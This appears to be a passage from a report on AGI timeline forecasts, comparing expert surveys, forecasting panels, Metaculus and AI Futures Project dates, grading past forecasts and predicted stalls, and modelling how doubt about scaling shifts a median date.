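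Some critics think AI can't supply the missing idea. In Sarma and colleagues' account of this view, combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, or building good world models, would take creative leaps that present systems can't reliably make, so people would have to make them first. If the critics are right, it is a mistake to assume that AI research will speed up just when progress needs a new idea.

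Adam Marblestone, the former DeepMind scientist, takes a milder position. He told Transformer that scaling wouldn't have to solve continual learning directly, because a scaled-up model doing research "might invent a way to solve continual learning". But he doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks it will be too hard for language models to move beyond the current paradigm.

The mathematical results of 2026 count against the broad claim that these systems can't produce anything new, but they count less against the narrower claim that they can't invent architectures. In the January remarks that Marcus quotes, Hassabis distinguished between solving a conjecture and coming up with an important one. A mathematician who gives a model an open problem has already decided that the problem matters, whereas someone looking for a successor to the transformer doesn't know which problem to solve. However,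 a developer can test an architecture by training a small version and seeing whether it performs better, and mathematical conjectures have no such test. A system with modest judgement could therefore try thousands of designs, though a design that only works at great scale would fail the small test.

Even if the critics are right, the delay need not be long. People would have to supply the idea, but AI could still write the code, run the experiments and rule out failures sooner. Even if AI were no help, Alexander's formula would still give a 25% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years, because it makes no allowance for AI researchers. The critics' argument removes one reason to expect a short search. To give a reason to expect a long one, they would need to show that the missing idea is unusually hard for people to find, or that several ideas are missing.

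Hassabis has proposed testing for original discovery by asking whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could make the discoveries Einstein made in 1905 (Exame, *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos*, 2026). A test closer to this dispute would be to train a model only on material from before 2017, give it the means to run experiments, and see whether it came up with the transformer or something as good. If it did, that would refute the claim that language models can't invent a better architecture. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a model trained without the past decade's text would also know less about programming and might simply be worse at research.

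## What expert surveys and forecasting panels say

In surveys, most AI researchers doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI. Other surveys and AI forecasters mostly put AGI, or something close to it, between 2027 and 2050. These findings are compatible, but both depend heavily on who answered and on the exact question.

### Whether scaling will be enough

The best-known figure comes from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The AAAI surveyed 475 people, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Most respondents were academics (67%), and 19% came from corporate research (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth were students, and more than half were in North America.

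The question covers only one route to AGI, not when AGI will arrive or how much researchers would have to add to current methods. Someone who thinks deep learning is a dead end and someone who thinks it needs one modest invention would both answer "unlikely". Demis Hassabis might too, because he would bet that one or two breakthroughs are still missing, yet he expects AGI in two or three years.

It is also unclear what respondents counted as "current AI approaches". AAAI's project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and respondents may have disagreed about whether to include them.

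The 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. In the reasoning group, 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, an approach the leading AI companies use much less. If the people who answered on AGI were similar, many of them doubted the basic design of language models as well as the value of scale. They may still have thought AGI possible. According to the report's chapter on embodied AI, there are "no intrinsic obstacles" to building agents that match human performance.

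News reports often made the result sound stronger than it was. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the figure accurately, but its headline replaces the question's "current AI approaches" with "language models". Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* says hundreds of researchers think the field is pursuing AGI the wrong way, but a researcher can think language models are necessary but not enough. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* rewords the question as one about adding computing power and data, which leaves out training improvements that respondents might have counted as part of current approaches. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* gives nearly the opposite impression of the same survey.

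### When machines will do every task

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about AI timelines since 2016. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions that year were nearly identical to those in 2016 and 2022, so the surveys can show how opinion has changed. The main question asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts fits a curve of probability over time to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

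That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The last figure comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth survey. AI Impacts collected that survey's answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, so they predate GPT-5 and all later releases.

Between 2016 and 2024 the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are time passing, and the other 19 are a change in the forecast date. Most of that change came in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. AI Impacts also widened its sample in 2023 from two leading publication venues to six, and the number of respondents rose from about 700 to 2,778, so some of the shift could reflect different people answering.

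The average forecast doesn't show how widely researchers disagree. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A headline that reports only the 2047 date omits the 10% chance that researchers, on average, gave to HLMI arriving within four years.

### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which it calls full automation of labor. In 2022 the 50% date was 2164. It fell to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, still 56 years after the date for HLMI.

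These dates are hard to reconcile. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should be possible no later than HLMI, and at any date $t$ a consistent forecaster would have

$$P(\text{full automation by } t) \ \ge\ P(\text{HLMI by } t)$$

The survey's answers go the other way. Individual participants did not necessarily contradict themselves, because *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that some were asked about HLMI and others about full automation. But two large groups from the same pool of researchers should not differ by half a century on almost the same event. The most likely explanation is a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes how probable an event seems. "Every task" is abstract, whereas the occupation question follows questions about particular jobs, which may lead people to imagine the difficulties of each.

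Small differences in probability can also produce large differences in distant dates. Suppose the average forecast gives full automation a 47% chance by 2088 and adds 0.3 percentage points each year after that. It reaches 50% in 2098. If everyone became three points more confident, the 50% date would move ten years earlier. A gap of 56 years therefore means that neither date is precise, but the two groups' expectations may not be completely different.

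The framing effect matters less when measuring changes over time, because AI Impacts uses the same wording in each survey. Since 2022 the date for HLMI has moved 18 years earlier, and the date for full automation 66 years earlier. The answers to both questions suggest that researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, although the two dates differ.

### Who answers

For its latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. A sample of that size gives a result of 50% a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for differences between the people who replied and those who didn't. If 50% of the researchers who replied held some view and 40% of those who didn't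 reply held it, the true share would be 41%.

Selection bias could make the surveys' dates too early or too late, and it is hard to say which. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their field's potential. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the lead author's summary of the previous survey, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk had ignored the invitation. The response rate for that survey was 15%. Either kind of bias could make the dates too early if the missing researchers also expect slower progress. But Portfolio reports that the latest survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. Their employees see unreleased models, and many expect AGI soon, so including too few of them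 could make the dates too late, though they also have a financial interest in the answer.

AAAI's survey has a similar problem because most of its respondents were academics, who have less reason to promote scaling and less access to the computers companies use to test it. Neither survey therefore shows what the people building the largest models would say anonymously.

### Repeated forecasts by panels

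The Forecasting Research Institute periodically puts new questions to experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means a system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. No person meets that standard, which would require being better than nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and translators, among others.

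These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, or more exactly that most of the panel will agree by then that it exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Without the assumption, the dates would be later. A person who gave exactly these answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. That chance wouldn't reach 50% until the year in which the conditional forecast reached 62.5%, since $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$.

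Asking about the panel's future opinion avoids the need for an objective test for AGI, but the answers then predict what experts will think, which may differ from what happens. In an earlier wave of the panel, the Institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would pick each as the best match. Its report first presented the average answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. But an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, and thought 23% of her colleagues would call it rapid, should have answered 23% for rapid progress while giving it no chance of happening. The Institute changed the wording after criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question has the same difficulty, because experts might take years to agree that a system qualifies.

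The panel expects some milestones much sooner than AGI. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The experts therefore expect AI to meet the Institute's definition of AGI about 20 years after it can reliably do a day's programming. People who extrapolate from time horizons tend to expect a far shorter gap.

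On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for "weakly general" AI was August 2028, with about 1,800 forecasters, and its median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, with about 1,900. These dates haven't moved steadily earlier as AI has improved. The median for weakly general AI was about two years away in both March 2023 and July 2026. Benjamin Todd reports that the median for the stricter question, on the first general AI system, was around 50 years away in 2020 and had dropped to 2031 by late 2024. It has since moved later by more than a year.

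Part of the delay may come from how the questions are written. One system has to pass every test, including learning an old video game, and a company gains little by running the tests on its model, so the forecast depends partly on when someone decides to run them. Metaculus forecasters also volunteer, and people who follow AI closely are probably more likely to take part. The July medians came before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so they may already be out of date.

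### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Dates from the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, have moved in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known forecaster, still had 2027 as his median year for AGI in January 2025. He moved it to 2028 the next month, partly because he had become convinced that important gaps would remain even after AI scored well on benchmarks, and to the end of 2029 by August. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. One important reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

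eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described this as backpedaling. As Longterm Wiki summarises the project's reply, several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing a mode with a median. The scenario in *AI 2027* followed the forecasters' most likely year (the mode), while the new figures were the years by which they gave even odds (the median). A forecaster who thinks AGI could take decades will have a median later than his mode, so moving from one to the other looks like a delay even if his opinion hasn't changed.

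The dates then moved earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, and Kokotajlo now thought they were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date about six months closer, so some of the shift came from a new judgement about how hard the job is.

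Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 also assumes that each doubling of the 80% horizon takes less time than the last. The best 80% horizon was about an hour and a half when the Forecasting Research Institute began its spring survey. Getting from there to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings. At a steady four months each, they would take nearly three and a half years, until autumn 2029.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that people disagree strongly about this assumption, and that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred a new method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that the extra speed from AI doubles at regular intervals. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5, and successive doublings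 would bring them to 2, 3 and then 5 times their original speed. The forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

The change in November was much larger. METR's researchers had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though they wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4%. All the project's forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than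 have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The November post focuses on the AI researcher rather than the automated coder. But a company that no longer needed human researchers would presumably not need human programmers either, so the new forecast implies an automated coder in 2027 or sooner. Press reports that give Kokotajlo's AGI forecast as 2034 are outdated, since by August he already gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

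Eli Lifland and colleagues checked their conclusion with several simple extrapolations. Most pointed to the second half of 2027, while one based on how much employees say AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence because most of the methods rely on recent data from a single company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland moved his median for the AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 because of METR's report. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

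In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026, Ramez Naam rejects forecasts of this kind. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's benchmark implies. He says the length of task that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. He uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures of the same quality, while the project's November forecast relies largely on Anthropic. Both could be right about their own evidence if the companies differ, or if faster research doesn't require AI to complete long tasks without help. Comparable figures from all three companies would help settle the dispute.

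Forecasts differ widely even among people who worked on the same scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He allows for late dates because AI might need a better way to learn continuously than written notes, or a compute shortage around 2028 might slow progress more than he expects.

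### Comparing the dates

Each date in the table is a median, meaning the source gives a 50% chance that the milestone, as the source defines it, will be reached by then. Kokotajlo made his forecast for an automated coder in April 2026, and the project's later forecasts imply that it would arrive sooner.

| Source | What has to exist | Date asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
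| AI Impacts, full automation | Machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
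| Metaculus, "weakly general" | One system that passes a short list of tests | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI" | One system that passes harder tests, including robotics | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Automated coder (Kokotajlo's own forecast) | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

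Differences in definition explain some of the spread in forecasts. An automated coder should arrive before a system that can do every office job, and robotics could delay Metaculus's stricter milestone. But HLMI requires machines to do physical work and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI doesn't, yet AI Impacts' respondents expect HLMI eight years earlier than the Institute's experts expect AGI. Much of that difference must come from who was surveyed and how they were asked.

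### Doubting scale and expecting AGI soon

In a small survey from October 2026, the online publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI whether current methods could lead to AGI and when it would arrive. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Yet 66% thought AGI already existed (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or in three to five years (19.4%).

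Since 52.4% and 66% add up to more than 100%, the two groups must overlap. At least 19 of the 103 respondents (18.4%), and possibly many more, thought both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that AGI would arrive within five years or was already here. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. That is an easier standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's. The sample is too small, and its makeup too uncertain, to represent the field, but it shows that some researchers hold both views.

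A researcher can consistently answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question about whether scaling alone will be enough and still expect AGI within 20 years. Suppose she gives scaling alone a 20% chance of being enough, and thinks that if it is, AGI is 90% likely by 2045. If it isn't, she sees a 50% chance that someone will find the missing idea and build AGI by then. Her total probability of AGI by 2045 is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5$, or 58%.

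Researchers therefore come closest to consensus on method, at least among academics, most of whom thought in early 2025 that AGI would take more than scale. They agree much less about dates. The people interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected AI to speed up programming first, then take over parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole research projects. But they differed widely on when this would happen and how fast progress would then become.

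Expected dates have become earlier in AI Impacts' surveys since 2016 and in the AI Futures Project's forecasts during 2026, but not on Metaculus since late 2024. It is harder to tell whether opinion about scaling has changed. The drop from AAAI's 76% to Cybernews's 52.4% doesn't establish that confidence in current methods has grown, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. AAAI would have to ask its members the same question again to find out.

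## How earlier forecasts of progress and of stalls turned out

Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, though some overestimated it. Several announcements of a stall came shortly before large advances.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of results with what superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and he himself had expected. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. Todd used people's central estimates, many from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, so his comparison shows which way people erred but not whether their probabilities were well calibrated.

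Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI had passed that by the end of 2025, and its score of 94% in September 2026 was close to the 97% he had expected for 2030. The outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and in the other two AI progressed much faster than he had forecast.

He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also thought in percentage points when scores were growing by multiples. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% after another 18 months, while doubling every six months gives 32%.

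The Institute's panel made similar errors. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33%, or five problems out of 15, soon after the survey closed. With so few problems, a model with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62% could plausibly get five right, so the score is weak evidence of how much the models had improved.

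The panel's time-horizon forecast looked too low almost as quickly. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from an hour and a half to 3 hours 24 minutes by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, which is close to METR's average since 2019 but much slower than its trend since 2024. Like Todd a year earlier, they seem to have given too much weight to the older trend.

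Mathematics produced the largest surprise. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of such an advance by the end of 2027 at 7%. OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes result still awaits validation, so strictly these forecasts remain unsettled, but AI has solved hundreds of lesser open problems, which makes all of them look too cautious. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

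Some forecasters did not underestimate the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who forecast 2025's results in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most were followers of the site, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure | Level when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
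| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These enthusiasts were nearly right about two of the benchmarks and too optimistic about one, so Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI doesn't fit them well. But even they underestimated the revenue by almost half. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

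### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made enough numerical predictions for its authors to compare its pace with actual progress. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had coding fully automated about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 32 months, until late 2027.

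The figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern compute, so the project preferred to average over categories. The worst benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast. Time horizons grew at only 66% of the pace shown in a graph the project had published, but that graph contained an error, and they were on pace with the corrected version.

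In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the overall grade to 70–90%, and used 75% for their own extrapolation. They still counted some clear misses. The scenario described China merging its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, which had not happened, and public concern had barely moved in the survey they used to track it. Revenue was far ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annual revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

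The scenario's own authors gave all these grades. Grading a story as a forecast is also only partly fair. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. Other authors expected everything to take longer.

Kokotajlo had earned some trust with his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander judged it largely right in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, though he is also one of Kokotajlo's co-authors. Two of the errors Alexander lists were events that came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. The US restricted chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. The wave of AI-generated propaganda Kokotajlo predicted didn't appear.

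Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research first overestimated AI progress, then underestimated it. Early in 2025 he thought that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress that year, with a 50% time horizon of about eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of about three and a half hours. Greenblatt wrote in August that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without any very large jump, and he cut his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He expected time horizons to double roughly every 170 days. At that rate they would have reached seven and a half hours when Claude Opus 4.6 was released six months later, but METR measured about 12 hours for that model.

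Greenblatt was too cautious again in 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that Greenblatt expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, whereas METR's November report estimated that research at Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz considers that pace several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

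Company leaders' forecasts have missed more conspicuously. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists these as failures: Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The site had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so the success rate of those it graded is weak evidence about leaders' forecasts in general.

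Some forecasts also missed by more than others. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90% of its merged code, so Amodei's forecast came true within a year of its deadline, though only at his own company. Coding agents were earning significant revenue in 2025, and whether they had "joined the workforce" depends partly on what the phrase means. Musk's prediction wasn't close. Todd suggests that if a leader says something will happen in six months, you should expect it in six to 18. That range fits Amodei's claim about code but not Musk's prediction.

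Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, one of the boldest company predictions, and that date is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance at about 6%, using its own definition because Anthropic's was too vague to test. It still gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

### Predicted stalls

Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, that making neural networks larger would not give them reliable reasoning or a grasp of truth. The title was wrong if it meant that scaling would soon stop improving models. GPT-4, released a year later, was mostly a product of larger-scale pretraining and was far more capable than its predecessor.

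In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus replies that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling. He thinks much of the recent progress came from symbolic tools such as code interpreters and verification software, which would support his case for combining neural networks with symbols. He has a point about pure scaling, since developers did add more than scale. But someone who read the essay's title in 2022 and expected AI to level off would have been badly misled. His argument is also hard to test if every addition to a language model counts as evidence for it.

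The next wave of reports that AI was hitting a wall came in November 2024. The Information and other outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Orion became GPT-4.5, whose poor reception suggests the reports were right that companies were getting less than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. But AI as a whole was not stalling, since overall progress had sped up that year. Even for pretraining, "plateaued" was probably too strong, because GPT-4.5 stayed close to the trend for its compute.

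GPT-5 set off a third round of stall forecasts in August 2025. Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that its benchmark gains over its predecessor looked marginal and that many users found it less pleasant to talk to. The disappointment had some basis. In Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, GPT-5 scores 150 on the capabilities index and o3, released less than four months earlier, scores 147. That is a rate of nine or ten points a year, below the trend of about 15. But GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 the following March, which put growth over those seven months back at 15 points a year. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was too short a period to extrapolate from.

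Some people who spoke of a wall were more careful. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, saw "a clear possibility" of one but called it unlikely, so he isn't refuted by the fact that it hasn't happened yet. Claims of a wall continued after GPT-5, and the Brookings Institution published one in February 2026.

### Why skill at benchmarks may not carry over to AGI

Benchmark forecasts come due within a year or two and usually have a clear answer, unlike most forecasts of AGI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The 421 forecasters provide one of the few direct tests of whether skill at forecasting benchmarks goes with skill at forecasting AGI. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted 2025's results about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could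 easily be due to chance.

This makes sense if people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Erdil can expect the same progress on benchmarks as Lifland and still think they are a poor guide to how close AGI is.

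Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks the 32 milestones that 352 AI experts forecast in 2016 and concludes that the forecasts, taken together, got the pace "just right". In AI Impacts' surveys, the date given for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence has moved 19 years earlier since 2016. If the newer date is closer to the truth, the 2016 group forecast the milestones well but did poorly on high-level machine intelligence, the question people care about most.

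Long-range models can also fail because a single number is wrong. Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters, but her earlier model of when transformative AI would arrive proved inaccurate, as did a later one by Tom Davidson. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander as saying that both models were close on how much companies would spend and how much compute a dollar would buy, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over four years, those rates compound to gains of about threefold and 81-fold. Cotra had said she was least sure of her estimate of algorithmic progress.

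Forecasters on all sides are often overconfident. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked his readers to answer questions about AI with ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On one question, about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer could fall inside more than half of them (Carlini 2025, *Forecasting AI 2025 update*).

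Forecasts are also harder to score when their conditions are vague. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks one forecaster's predictions for the year at its midpoint. The prediction about solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad was easy to score, because several AI systems got perfect marks. The prediction about writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch was harder, because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several mathematically minded readers doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write it up. Most definitions of AGI would cause similar arguments about whether they had been met.

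The best-known study of AGI predictions is *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published in 2012. They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions differed little from other people's. That range is suspiciously convenient, because it is near enough to matter but far enough away that few people will hold the forecaster to it. Two of the main current survey medians fall in the same range. AI Impacts' latest was 18 years ahead when respondents gave it, and the Forecasting Research Institute's is 24. But 95 statements from books, articles and talks are a small and uneven sample, and AI Impacts' median was 45 years ahead in 2016, so forecasts haven't always put AGI about 20 years away.

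The record is also lopsided, and more data wouldn't fix that. Until AGI exists, the only forecast dates for it that can be checked are those that have passed, and all of them were too early. A forecast of 2080 can't yet be shown to be too late. By contrast, a prediction that progress will hit a wall can never be proved wrong if it has no date. To be testable, it would need a measure and a deadline. For example, a forecaster could predict that the best score on Epoch's index will rise by less than five points in 2027 while the leading companies at least double their compute.

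## What a possible stall does to a timeline forecast

A forecaster who is unsure whether present methods will reach AGI can make one forecast for each case, weight each by how likely she thinks that case is, and add them up. The resulting date usually depends less on the weights than people might expect from the debate.

### Weighting the two cases

The numbers here are this report's own illustration and not a forecast. In the first case the current recipe is sufficient, and the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived halves every four years from the end of 2026, which gives a median of four years. In the second case someone has to find a missing idea. The chance of finding it within $t$ years is $t/(t+9)$, the rule of thumb based on the nine years since the transformer, and developers then need three years to scale the idea up. If $w$ is the weight on the first case, the chance of AGI within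 $t$ years is

$$P(t) = w\left(1-2^{-t/4}\right) + (1-w)\,\frac{t-3}{t+6}$$

for any $t$ of at least three years. For shorter periods the second term is zero, because nobody would have had time to scale up the idea.

The chance of AGI arriving within five years is 58% in the first case and 18% in the second. A forecaster who assigns an 80% probability to sufficiency, the first case, gets 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 18%, or 50%, so her median arrival date is the end of 2031.

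| Belief in sufficiency | Chance of AGI by end of 2030 | Median | Year by which the chance reaches 90% |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 80% | 42% | End of 2031 | 2046 |
| 50% | 30% | Late 2033 | 2066 |
| 20% | 18% | Mid-2036 | 2092 |

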